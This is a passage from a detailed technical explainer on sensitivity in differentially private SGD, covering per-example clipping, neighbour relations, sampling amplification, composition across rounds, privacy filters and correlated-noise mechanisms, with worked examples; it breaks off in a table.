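Clipping doesn't change a gradient whose length is at most C. It shortens a longer gradient to length C and keeps its direction. This distorts the average and can reduce accuracy. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, clipping is also the slowest part of the algorithm, because most software for training networks doesn't give easy access to the gradients of individual records.

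The division in step 6 shrinks the noise along with the gradients. With σ = 1, C = 1 and an expected batch of 1,000, the noise on each entry of the average has a standard deviation of 0.001. The divisor should be a public constant. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a divisor computed from the private data can weaken the guarantee.

Ordinary training often uses clipping to keep updates stable, and clipping the batch average is usually enough for that. This would be a poor choice for privacy. If the curator clipped only the sum of the gradients to length C, a single huge gradient could reverse the sum's direction, a change of 2C, even though the whole batch could contribute at most C. If the curator clips each gradient separately, each record contributes at most C, while 1,000 gradients that point the same way can still add up to 1,000C.

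All the gradients in a batch must also use the same parameters. Van Dijk and Nguyen explain that if one record's gradient updated the model before the next gradient was computed, that record would affect the later gradients as well as its own. Clipping would keep each later gradient within C, but each could still change by as much as 2C. Batch normalisation, a common technique, causes a similar problem because it rescales each record's intermediate values using averages over the batch. In one experiment, *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses group normalisation, which rescales each record separately.

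### C or 2C

We find the sensitivity of the clipped sum by comparing its values on two neighbouring datasets, using the same parameters θ and the same random draws for every record they share. We can use the same θ because it comes from earlier noisy outputs, and composition already accounts for their privacy loss.

Under add-or-remove, one dataset has an extra record x. If x is not in the batch, the two sums are equal. If x is in the batch, the sums differ only by the clipped gradient of x, whose length is at most C. Any gradient of length C or more is clipped to length C, so the sensitivity is exactly C whenever such a gradient is possible.

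Under replace, x′ takes the place of x, so the sums differ by the clipped gradient of x minus that of x′. By the triangle inequality, this difference has length at most C + C = 2C. It reaches 2C when the two gradients point in opposite directions and each has length C or more before clipping. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, also give C for add-or-remove and 2C for replace. They use a third neighbour relation as well, zero-out, which replaces a record with an empty one whose gradient is zero. The sensitivity is then C, as under add-or-remove, but the number of records stays the same.

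Neither derivation uses the number of parameters, the size of the batch or the shape of the loss function. Both apply to any procedure that gives each record a vector of limited length. For example, *On the accuracy and efficiency of group-wise clipping in differentially private optimization* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides each gradient by its length plus 0.01. This lengthens most short gradients and shortens long ones, but the result is always shorter than 1, so the add-or-remove sensitivity is at most 1.

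The sensitivity depends on how the curator draws the batch. If every batch has exactly m records, removing a record from the dataset frees a place in the batch for another one, so the sums can differ by 2C even under add-or-remove. Van Dijk and Nguyen note that drawing each record independently avoids the extra factor of 2, provided an observer can't learn the actual size of the batch.

Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a record. C usually bounds the contribution of one training example, but someone who contributed ten examples could have all ten in the same batch and change the sum by up to 10C. To protect people rather than examples, a curator can combine each person's gradients and clip the result to C. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a banking assistant for which protecting single conversations may not stop the model from memorising an account number that appears in several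 of them.

Because the correct value depends on such choices, some software calculates it automatically. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) describes a library whose clipping function comes with a sensitivity value, which helps prevent programmers from adding the wrong amount of noise. In JAX Privacy's *Source code for jax_privacy.clipping*, this value is the length bound under add-or-remove and twice that under replace. The JAX Privacy documentation advises users to look up the value rather than derive it from the settings, since it also depends on options such as rescaling and clipping by layer.

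### A batch of four, worked by hand

Take a model with two parameters, a clipping bound of C = 5, and a batch of four records.

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient | Change in clipped sum if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (6, 8) | 10 | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 2.2 | (−1, 2) | 2.2 |
| 4 | (30, −40) | 50 | (3, −4) | 5 |

The raw gradients add up to (38, −30). Removing record 4 leaves (8, 10), a change of length 50. The clipped gradients add up to (8, 2). Removing record 4 leaves (5, 6), so the sum changes by (3, −4), which has length 5, exactly C. Sensitivity measures the distance between the two sums, not the difference between their lengths, which are 8.2 and 7.8 for the clipped gradients.

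Now suppose that a record with gradient (−30, 40) replaces record 4. The new record's clipped gradient is (−3, 4), so the sum becomes (2, 10). The change is (−6, 8), which has length 10, or 2C.

With σ = 1, the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 5. If the draws are −4 and 3, the noisy sum is (4, 5). Dividing by an expected batch size of 4 gives (1, 1.25), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the two parameters fall by 0.1 and 0.125. Here the noise is about as large as the clipped sum. With 400 records in the same proportions, the clipped sum would be (800, 200), but the noise would still have a standard deviation of 5. This is why private training generally uses large batches.

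### Clipping each layer separately

Some implementations clip the part of the gradient that belongs to each layer of the network instead of clipping the whole gradient at once. If there are M layers and each part has length at most C, the squared length of the whole is at most

C² + C² + … + C² = MC²,

so its length is at most C√M. This is the sensitivity under add-or-remove, and a record reaches it if its gradient hits the limit in every layer at once. Under replace it doubles to 2C√M. With 100 layers and C = 1, the add-or-remove sensitivity is 10.

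If each parameter in the two-parameter example counts as a layer, clipping each entry of (30, −40) to 5 gives (5, −5), which has length 5√2, or about 7.1. Unlike clipping the whole gradient, this also changes the gradient's direction.

*Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives the same factor by treating each layer as a separate release and composing them. If each of the M layers gets noise of standard deviation σC, the M releases together give as much privacy as one release with a noise multiplier of σ/√M. To keep the original guarantee, the curator can raise the noise to σC√M or lower each layer's clipping bound to C/√M. Bu and colleagues describe this second option as the simplest. With 100 layers and a total bound of 1, it gives each layer a bound of 0.1.

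Layers can also have different bounds, C₁ to C_M. The sensitivity is then the square root of C₁² + C₂² + … + C_M², which is the general formula that He and colleagues use. For example, two layers with bounds of 3 and 4 have a combined sensitivity of 5. Both layers can then get noise of standard deviation 5σ, or the noise can be proportional to each layer's bound, with standard deviations of 3√2·σ and 4√2·σ (about 4.2σ and 5.7σ). Both options give the same privacy guarantee.

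Clipping by layer is mainly a way to save time and memory. Software computes a gradient from the last layer to the first, so the length of the whole gradient is unknown until the end, but each layer's part can be clipped and added to the sum as soon as it is computed. He et al. applied the same idea to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that was too large for one processor. They clipped the part on each device separately and made its noise proportional to that device's bound, so the devices didn't have to exchange gradient lengths.

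### Why random batches lower the privacy cost

A record affects a round only if it is in that round's batch. With a sampling rate of q = 0.01, that happens in about one round in a hundred, and an observer who can't see the batches doesn't know which rounds those are. The resulting gain in privacy is called amplification by sampling.

Suppose that a round would be ε-private if every record took part, and fix the draws for everyone except Alice. For any set of outputs, let p be its probability if Alice is left out. If she is drawn, the probability is at most e^ε·p. Since she is drawn with probability q, her presence in the dataset gives a probability of at most

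(1 − q)·p + q·e^ε·p = (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·p.

Averaging over everyone else's draws preserves this bound, and the bound in the other direction is no larger. The round's ε therefore falls to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), which is close to qε when ε is small, and any δ falls to qδ. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and q = 0.01, the new ε is about 0.0065 and the new δ is 0.0000001.

Abadi and colleagues analyse the sampled round directly for Gaussian noise. In units of C, the relevant distribution without Alice is a bell curve centred at 0. With her, it is a mixture with weight 1 − q on that curve and weight q on one centred at 1. With σ = 1 and q = 0.01, an observer who starts from even odds can pick the right dataset at most 50.2% of the time, compared with 69% without sampling.

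The sensitivity is still C, because sampling does not shrink Alice's contribution when she is drawn. If a curator scaled the noise to her average influence, qC, its standard deviation would be only 0.01C. In the 1% of rounds that include her, a contribution of length C would be 100 standard deviations from zero, and an observer who knew the rest of the sum would certainly notice it. The δ for a single round would be about 0.01, which is far too large for a dataset of any size.

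Sampling also helps less when an observer sees many rounds and the noise is small. Ertan and van Dijk study shuffling, in which the curator randomly orders the dataset and cuts it into M batches, so each record appears in exactly one batch per pass. They prove that if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), an observer who knows everyone else's contributions can pick the right dataset much more often than by guessing. With 1,000 batches, the threshold is about 0.27, and below it the observer is right at least 72% of the time. At that threshold, a full-length contribution is 3.7 times the standard deviation of the noise, about as large as the largest of 1,000 noise draws, so it tends to stand out. They prove a similar limit, up to a constant factor, for batches drawn independently.

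Most implementations shuffle the data but report an ε calculated for independent draws, according to Ertan and van Dijk. Independent draws require slow random access to large datasets and produce batches of varying size, which standard software handles poorly. But Chua and colleagues had earlier shown that shuffling can give a weaker guarantee, so the reported ε may be too low. Newer sampling schemes assign each record to one or more randomly chosen rounds. They are about as practical as shuffling, and their privacy guarantees are closer to those of independent draws.

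## Why does the influence of one example change between batches and rounds?

In DP-SGD the clipping bound C usually stays fixed throughout training, but gradient lengths change as the model does, and every batch holds different records. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*, argue that sensitivity therefore varies from batch to batch, and that C is often a loose estimate of it. They say that in federated learning, sensitivity also "can be different for different local iterations at different clients and rounds". Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with many clients, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, some clients download the model, take several training steps on their own data (the local iterations), and send the resulting changes to a server, which averages them.

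The paper's default experiment uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In each of 100 rounds, 100 clients each take 100 steps on batches of five images. That makes a million batches, each of which would have its own sensitivity.

But the definition that Wei and colleagues give is that of global sensitivity, and a maximum over all pairs of neighbours cannot depend on the batch at hand. What varies must be something else. Four quantities are easy to confuse here:

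- The **global sensitivity** of the clipped step is the largest change that one record can make to the clipped sum, over all batches and all models that training might reach.
- The **local sensitivity** at a batch is the largest change that one record can make to the sum for that batch, at the current model.
- The **batch maximum** is the length of the longest clipped gradient in the batch.
- The **per-instance sensitivity** is the change made by one named record.

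### The local sensitivity of a clipped sum

Let ḡ(x) be the clipped gradient of record x at the current parameters θ, which are held fixed, and let f(B) be the sum of the clipped gradients in batch B. Under the add-or-remove relation, removing record i from B changes the sum by ‖ḡ(i)‖, and adding a new record x changes it by ‖ḡ(x)‖.

The newcomer can be any admissible record, meaning any record that the curator would accept, whether or not anyone in the dataset has one like it. Let R(θ) be the length of the longest clipped gradient that any admissible record could produce at θ. The records already in the batch are admissible too, so removing one of them never changes the sum by more than R(θ). Therefore

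LS(B) = R(θ), for every batch B.

This local sensitivity does not depend on the other records in the batch, and it is the same even if the batch is empty. R(θ) is at most C, and it equals C whenever some admissible record has a gradient of length C or more.

Wei and colleagues are therefore partly right. R(θ) depends on the model, so it can change between rounds and between local iterations, but two batches at the same model have the same local sensitivity. R(θ) can also differ between clients, because their copies of the model drift apart as they train. When a round begins, however, all the clients have the same model, so if they accept the same kinds of record, they have the same R(θ), whatever their data look like.

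In the one-parameter model that predicts w·x, with slope 2x(wx − y) for a correct answer y, the steepest slope that any accepted record can produce, R(θ), depends on w. Suppose the curator accepts inputs from 0 to 2 and answers from 0 to 10. At w = 3, R(θ) is 24, reached at x = 2 and y = 0. At w = 2.5, it is 20, the smallest value it takes for any w. With a clipping threshold of C = 22, the local sensitivity therefore falls from 22 to 20 as w moves from 3 to 2.5. With C = 20 or less, the local sensitivity equals C at every w.

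R(θ) also need not shrink as the model improves. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is usually trained with cross-entropy loss. For a given photograph, the length of the gradient is then proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If the network gives a photograph a 99% chance of showing a cat, the gap is 0.01 when the label is "cat" and 0.99 when it is "dog". Before clipping, the gradient with the wrong label is therefore 99 times as long as the gradient with the correct one, and points the opposite way. More training might raise the predicted probability to 99.9%, which would increase that ratio to 999. R(θ) depends on the admissible records that the model fits worst, and these may be very different from the records in the dataset.

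R(θ) depends only on the model and on which records the curator accepts. In DP-SGD, earlier noisy rounds have already released the model, so calculating R(θ) would use no further private data. But for a large network, it would require searching every possible image and label for the longest gradient. A network can also be designed to limit its gradients. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026) does this for part of a diffusion model, a type of model that generates data by gradually removing noise, and derives a worst-case bound on the gradient of any example. DP-SGD avoids the search by clipping each example's gradient to length C, which bounds R(θ) at every model.

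### What the batch maximum leaves out

*Gradient Leakage Attack Resilient Deep Learning* (Wei and Liu, 2021) uses the batch maximum as the sensitivity of a training step. If any gradient in the batch is longer than C, the batch maximum is C. If all of them are shorter, Wei and Liu regard C as too loose and use the length of the longest gradient instead. The 2023 paper repeats this argument and calls that length "a tight estimation of sensitivity".

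The batch maximum is exactly how far the sum can move if one record is removed from the batch. It does not limit how far the sum can move if a record is added. If the longest gradient in a batch has length 1 and C is 4, a new record could still move the sum by 4. If every gradient in the batch were zero, the batch maximum would be zero, but the local sensitivity would still be R(θ).

Wei and Liu scale the noise to the batch maximum, but under add-or-remove this is a lower bound on the local sensitivity, and calibrating noise requires an upper bound.

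### When the rest of the batch does matter

Under the replace relation, the local sensitivity of a clipped sum does depend on the batch, because the departing gradient matters as well as the new one. Suppose that admissible records can produce a gradient of length R(θ) in any direction. The worst replacement then swaps the longest gradient in the batch for one of length R(θ) that points the opposite way, so

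LS(B) = (batch maximum) + R(θ).

The local sensitivity is R(θ) if every gradient in the batch is zero, and 2R(θ) if one of them has the greatest possible length. The contents of the batch can therefore change it by at most a factor of 2. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the fixed value 2C for language models, which is large enough for every batch.

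Averaging also makes the rest of the batch matter, if the curator divides by the actual number of records. Let the batch have m records whose clipped gradients have mean μ. When record x joins, the new mean is (mμ + ḡ(x))/(m + 1). Subtracting μ gives a change of

(ḡ(x) − μ)/(m + 1).

Removing record i instead changes the mean by (μ − ḡ(i))/(m − 1). In both cases, a record's influence is proportional to the distance between its gradient and the batch mean. A record with a large gradient therefore has no influence if its gradient equals the mean, while a record with a zero gradient moves the mean towards zero.

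Most records in a large batch have little effect on the mean, but *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) points out that one record can move it by C when a batch grows from one record to two. If the first gradient has length C and the second has the same length in the opposite direction, the mean falls from length C to zero. DP-SGD limits the change to C/L by dividing the sum by a fixed number L instead of the actual batch size. For L = 128, the batch size in most of the paper's experiments, noise scaled to the worst case would be 128 times as large for the true mean as for DP-SGD's average. The local sensitivity of DP-SGD's average is R(θ)/L.

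### The sensitivity distribution

Thudi and colleagues also study how one record's influence varies across the batches it might join. Let U be the rule that turns a batch into an update, and let x* be a named record. Draw a batch B at random from the rest of the dataset, and calculate

Δ(B) = ‖U(B) − U(B ∪ {x*})‖.

For a particular batch, this is the per-instance sensitivity of x*. Because the batch is random, Δ(B) is random too, and Thudi and colleagues call it a sensitivity distribution. The standard privacy analysis uses only an upper limit that holds for every batch and every record. They instead use averages over the batches, of the form

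(average of Δ(B)^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives more weight to the batches in which x* has the most influence, and as p grows, the result approaches the largest possible Δ(B). The aim is to estimate more tightly what training reveals about particular records.

For the sum used in DP-SGD, Δ(B) is ‖ḡ(x*)‖, the length of the record's own clipped gradient. For a given model, this length is the same for every batch, so the distribution of Δ(B) has only one value. The length changes between rounds because the model changes.

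When gradients are summed, a record that resembles thousands of others gets no direct protection from them, because adding or removing it still moves the sum by the full length of its gradient. The resemblance may help indirectly, since a model usually learns to fit common kinds of record, which makes their gradients short. If the sum is divided by the actual batch size to give a true mean, the resemblance helps directly, because a typical record's gradient is close to the batch mean and removing it changes that mean very little.

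Anyone with the model and the record can calculate the record's influence on the sum, but estimating its influence on the mean requires drawing batches from the whole dataset.

To analyse the privacy of averages, Thudi and colleagues use a second version that compares whole batches drawn from two neighbouring datasets. In its simplest case, two batches from one dataset give updates a and b, and a batch from the other gives update c. Their formula then reduces to

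−2(a − c)·(b − c),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is zero if c equals a or b, and it is close to zero if most batches in both datasets give similar updates.

### Two small batches

Suppose a model has two parameters and a clipping threshold of C = 5. At the current parameters, an admissible record can produce a gradient of length up to 4 in any direction, and at some other parameters the maximum length is 5. Batch A has the gradients (3, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 0), with mean (2, 0). Batch B has the gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with mean (0, 0). A record z, with gradient (2, 0), may join either batch. All of these gradients are shorter than C, so none is clipped.

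| Quantity | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Global sensitivity of the sum, add-or-remove | 5 | 5 |
| Local sensitivity of the sum, add-or-remove | 4 | 4 |
| Batch maximum | 3 | 1 |
| Per-instance sensitivity of z in the sum | 2 | 2 |
| Local sensitivity of the sum, replace | 7 | 5 |
| Local sensitivity of the mean, add-or-remove | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Per-instance sensitivity of z in the mean | 0 | 0.4 |

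The batch maximum is the only one of the four quantities for the sum under add-or-remove that differs between the batches. In batch B it is 1, but z would move the sum by 2, and the worst admissible record would move it by 4.

When one record is replaced, the largest change to batch A's sum comes from swapping (3, 0) for (−4, 0), which moves the sum by 7. The longest gradient in batch B has length 1, so the largest change to its sum is 5.

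The added record that moves the mean of batch A the most has gradient (−4, 0), which is 6 away from that mean. The new batch has five records, so the mean moves by 6/5 = 1.2. In batch B, adding any gradient of length 4 moves the mean by 4/5 = 0.8. Adding record z doesn't change the mean of batch A, because its gradient equals that mean, but it moves the mean of batch B by 2/5 = 0.4.

If A and B were the only possible batches and were equally likely, the sensitivity distribution of z for the sum would have all its probability at 2. For the mean, it would have half its probability at 0 and half at 0.4, with an average of 0.2.

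### Do gradients get shorter during training?

The argument for a smaller bound later in training is that records' gradients get shorter as the model improves. Wei and Liu say that towards the end of training, most examples have gradients of length at most C in each layer. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to "the nature of gradient descent".

Gradient descent tends to shorten the average gradient of the whole dataset, but the gradients of individual records can stay long and cancel out. In the one-parameter model, take two records with x = 1, one with the correct answer 0 and the other 10. The best choice is w = 5, where the slopes are 10 and −10. Their average is zero, so further training would not shorten either. Every gradient approaches zero only if the model fits every record almost exactly. Large networks can often do this in ordinary training, but noise and clipping make it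 harder.

Wei and Liu note that the trend depends on the model and the dataset. Their method gained much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *DPIS* (Wei and Xiao, 2022) reports a similar contrast. (Its first author, Jianxin Wei, is not the Wenqi Wei of the other two papers.) The DPIS method picks records with probability proportional to the length of their gradients, and it needs less noise when the total length is far below the maximum that clipping allows. The noise fell by 40–50% on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing pictures, but by only 10–20% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that gradients on CIFAR-10 stay closer to C.

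Wei and Xiao also found that gradients can grow during training. When they trained a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDb dataset, the mean gradient grew several times over, and gradient lengths varied between 3 and 10. On the three image datasets, the lengths stayed small throughout. A possible reason is that a recurrent network applies the same parameters at every word, so small changes in them compound. Over the 80 words the network read per review, a factor of 1.02 at each word multiplies to nearly 5.

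The privacy setting also affects gradient lengths. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tracked these lengths while privately adapting a small image model to recognise types of scene, over eight passes through the data. Gradients tended to be longer when ε was smaller, both with a very small clipping bound (0.1) and with a very large one (42). A smaller ε means more noise, which makes the data harder to fit. A curator who measures gradients in a non-private trial run may therefore underestimate how long they will be in the private run.

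Gradient lengths also fluctuate from step to step. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* records the length of every example's gradient and summarises them with high percentiles, such as the 95th and 99th, because single steps are so variable. Thudi and colleagues give indirect evidence that gradients get shorter during training for many MNIST and CIFAR-10 examples. Their estimate of an example's privacy loss in one step usually falls as training proceeds, and when gradients are summed, this estimate depends on the length of the example's gradient.

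### Language models

Recent measurements on language models are mixed. *NoEsis* (2025) adapted a language model with differential privacy and found that the gradient length fell over twelve passes through the data. In the first of its two stages, the typical length before clipping was around 1, which was also the clipping bound C.

Non-private training from scratch can show the opposite trend. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) describes a language model with 120 million parameters whose gradient more than doubled in length towards the end of a long run. Defazio attributes this to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Weight decay controls the ratio between the length of the gradient and the length of the parameter list, and this ratio shifts when the learning rate changes, as it does in most long runs.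 *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a steadier rise in a model with a billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The gradient grew quickly at first and then slowly, and most of its length came from the output layer.

A single batch can also make gradients spike. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) compared two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. Their gradients spiked at the same steps, which the report attributes to the contents of those batches. A higher learning rate made the spikes larger but did not change when they occurred.

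*Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports on 32 training runs of very small bilingual models. In 4,089 of 11.6 million updates, or about one in 2,800, the gradient was more than five times as long as the median of the previous hundred. The longest gradient had a length of 385, while the clipping threshold was 1. The paper notes that its small batches, of 8,192 tokens each, may have contributed to the high values.

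The non-private runs measured the gradient of a whole batch, which is an average over its training sequences, whereas DP-SGD clips the gradient of each record. An average is never longer than the longest gradient in it. If each sequence counts as one record, a batch gradient of length 385 means at least one record had a gradient at least that long. Rises and spikes in the average are therefore evidence of long individual gradients, but a decline does not show that individual gradients got shorter. For example, a thousand gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions have an average of length about 0.03, yet adding or removing any one of those records still changes the sum by 1.

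## How is sensitivity counted over many rounds?

Because gradients can shrink or grow during training, a curator may want a different sensitivity bound in each round. The same record can influence many rounds, so the privacy loss of a training run depends on how these bounds combine.

### Rounds with unequal bounds

In full-batch training, every record takes part in every round. Suppose that in round t the curator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation sₜ to a sum whose sensitivity is at most Δₜ. One record can then move the sum by up to Δₜ/sₜ standard deviations. Over the whole run, these ratios combine to

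μ = √((Δ₁/s₁)² + (Δ₂/s₂)² + …).

Dong, Roth and Su prove this rule in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). They call a mechanism μ-Gaussian differentially private if it hides a record at least as well as one Gaussian release with a noise multiplier of 1/μ. They regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline, and μ = 6 as giving almost no protection.

The squares come from the formula for distance. Dividing each round's output by its noise level gives every entry noise of standard deviation 1. If the scaled outputs are joined into one long list, changing one record moves the list by a distance whose square is the sum of the squared distances moved in each round. The Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of the move matters.

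Steinke's *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) derives the same result from the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability densities under the two datasets. For a Gaussian round with ratio Δ/s, the loss is also Gaussian, with mean (Δ/s)²/2 and variance (Δ/s)². Losses add up over the rounds, and because they are independent Gaussians, their total is Gaussian too.

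Over 100 rounds with Δ = 1 and s = 10, each round contributes 0.01 to the sum of squares, so μ = 1. With δ = 0.00001, ε is about 4.4. Adding up a separate ε for each round would give about 45.

If the sensitivity bound falls to 0.5 for the last 50 rounds while the noise stays at 10, each of those rounds adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squares. The sum is then 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so μ is about 0.79 and ε about 3.3. If the curator also halves the noise in those rounds, to 5, the ratio of sensitivity to noise returns to 0.1 and μ to 1, so the run has less noise but no extra privacy. Alternatively, the curator could leave the noise at 10 and run 150 more rounds at the lower bound, which would add 0.375 and bring the sum back to 1.

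If the noise is always σ times the current bound, μ after T rounds is √T/σ, however the bounds vary.

The gradients in a round may depend on earlier outputs, but the rule requires the curator to fix every ratio Δₜ/sₜ in advance. Each bound must hold whatever the earlier outputs are.

### Why sampled batches need numerical accounting

When the curator samples batches at rate q, a single μ describes a record's effect poorly, because the record's presence changes the output's distribution from one bell curve to a mixture of two. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, point out that the smallest valid μ for one sampled round is 1/σ for any q above zero, the same as without sampling. A sufficiently extreme output is strong evidence that the record was in the batch, and as outputs get more extreme, this evidence grows as fast as it would without sampling,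 so a smaller μ would understate it.

Combining these values of μ over 10,000 rounds with σ = 1 and q = 0.01 gives μ = 100, which promises nothing. An approximation in *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) gives

q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) ≈ 1.3.

One way to approximate the total privacy loss over many rounds uses the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small random losses roughly follows a bell curve. Such approximations can understate the loss, especially in the tails that determine a small δ.

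Privacy accountants, the programs that track privacy loss, can avoid the approximation by computing the total numerically. They tabulate the distribution of one round's privacy loss on a fine grid, then use the fast Fourier transform (FFT) to find the distribution of the sum over all rounds. That distribution gives the δ for any chosen ε. Rounds with different noise multipliers or sampling rates have different tables. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single μ can summarise a whole DP-SGD run with almost no error, even though it works badly for a single sampled round.

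The privacy calculation has to match how the curator draws batches. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, give settings for which ε is about 1 if each record joins a batch independently and more than 10 if every batch has a fixed size. They also show that the worst pair of neighbouring datasets for one round may not be the worst for several. Their counterexample uses Laplace noise on sampled batches and treats adding and removing a record as one relation. Analysing addition and removal separately, and reporting the larger ε, avoids the problem for Laplace and Gaussian noise.

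*Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) describes tight privacy accounting for shuffled batches as an open problem. It presents random allocation, a newer scheme that assigns each record to randomly chosen rounds, as the leading alternative to independent sampling. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) provides a numerical method for computing the privacy loss under random allocation.

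### Bounds chosen during the run

In several methods, the curator chooses each round's bound after seeing earlier noisy outputs. The ratios Δₜ/sₜ are then random, so the rule for ratios fixed in advance no longer applies directly.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced a remedy called a privacy filter. The curator sets a total privacy budget in advance. Before each round, the curator adds the round's privacy loss to the losses so far, and stops if the total would exceed the budget.

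For Gaussian noise on full batches, this flexibility adds no privacy loss. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that if the sum of the squared ratios does not exceed B² in any possible run, the whole run is B-Gaussian differentially private. Suppose B = 1 and the curator has used 0.5 of the budget on 50 rounds with a ratio of 0.1. If the curator then lowers the noise so that the ratio rises to 0.2, each further round uses 0.04. The filter allows 12 more rounds and blocks the 13th, which would bring the total to 1.02.

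This works because a Gaussian guarantee with a larger μ is worse by every measure of privacy. After a first round with ratio μ₁, every permitted continuation has a μ of at most √(B² − μ₁²). The curator can therefore treat the rest of the run as one Gaussian release with μ equal to that limit, and apply the ordinary rule.

Sampled rounds have no such ordering. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, give an example in which each record joins a batch with probability 0.5. After the first round, the curator chooses between two plans:

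- two rounds with a noise multiplier of 0.5;
- one round with a multiplier of 10 and one with a multiplier of 0.1.

The round with a multiplier of 0.1 almost always exposes a record that is in its batch. The other plan gives more moderate evidence, and neither plan is worse by every measure. Either plan fits the budget when combined with the first round. But if the curator uses the first output to choose between them, the run can leak more than the budget allows. So exact numerical accounting along the path actually taken is not a valid filter.

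Regehr and colleagues independently found the same failure. They also showed that, for mechanisms whose two output distributions are equally hard to tell apart in either direction, the guarantee weakens by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

One valid alternative uses Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an exponentially weighted average of the privacy loss in each round. These bounds add up even when the curator chooses them during the run, but converting the total to ε and δ loses some accuracy. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) builds filters from related measures and argues that choosing privacy parameters during a run need not carry a large penalty.

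Tran and colleagues propose a tighter filter for sampled Gaussian rounds, and a version that tracks each person's privacy loss separately. However, the filter relies on a central-limit approximation. In their simulations with q = 0.1, the approximate probabilities were off by as much as 0.01, which is a thousand times a δ of 0.00001, and the filter understated the privacy loss. It becomes accurate only when q is very close to 0 or 1.

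### Sensitivity over the whole run

Often no record takes part in every round. Suppose a dataset fills 1,000 batches and the curator goes through them ten times in the same order. Each record then takes part in only 10 of the 10,000 rounds.

The curator can treat the whole run as one function whose output is the list of all 10,000 gradient sums. Under the zero-out relation, emptying one record changes k of these sums by at most C each. The list therefore moves by at most

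√(C² + C² + … + C²) = √k · C,

which is about 3.2C for k = 10. With independent noise of standard deviation σC in every round, μ = √k/σ. Reaching μ = 1 takes a noise multiplier of 3.2, compared with 100 if a record could take part in all 10,000 rounds. This calculation does not require the batches to be random or secret.

A record also changes the model, which changes the later gradients of every other record. Pillutla and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, the curator can leave this indirect effect out of the sensitivity. The curator only needs to bound the whole-run sensitivity for every fixed sequence of models. The real run, whose models depend on earlier outputs, then has the same Gaussian guarantee. Pillutla and colleagues warn that this does not hold for every mechanism.

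The curator needs the sensitivity of the whole run when the noise in different rounds is correlated. The final model depends on the sum of all the noisy gradients, so the curator can reduce the total noise by making each round cancel part of the noise from earlier rounds. Researchers call this matrix factorisation, after the matrices that describe how the noise is related across rounds. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) derives the sensitivity for training that passes through the data several times.

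A simple recent version comes from Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *DP-λCGD*. In each round their algorithm makes a fresh Gaussian draw zₜ, but the noise it adds is

zₜ − λzₜ₋₁,

where λ is between 0 and 1. After three rounds the total noise is (1 − λ)z₁ + (1 − λ)z₂ + z₃. With λ = 0.5, the total after 100 rounds has a standard deviation 5.1 times that of one draw. With independent noise, it would be 10 times.

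An observer can use the correlation too. Adding λ times the previous noisy output to the current one, λ² times the one before that, and so on, leaves only the single draw zₜ as noise. In these combined outputs, a record's contribution appears with weight 1 in its own round, λ in the next, λ² in the one after, and so on. For a record that takes part once, the sensitivity is therefore

C√(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …),

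which is at most C/√(1 − λ²), or 1.15C for λ = 0.5. The draws must be 15% larger to compensate, which raises the total after 100 rounds from 5.1 to 5.9. That is still well below 10.

If a record takes part again before its earlier contribution has faded, the two contributions overlap. In the worst case both gradients point the same way and add up. To find the sensitivity for k participations at least b rounds apart, write out the weights that each contribution has in every round. Then add the k lists, entry by entry, and multiply the L2 length of the result by C. In a long run, this gives the following sensitivities, in units of C:

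| λ | One round | Two consecutive rounds | Two rounds, 10 apart | Two rounds, 100 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent noise) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
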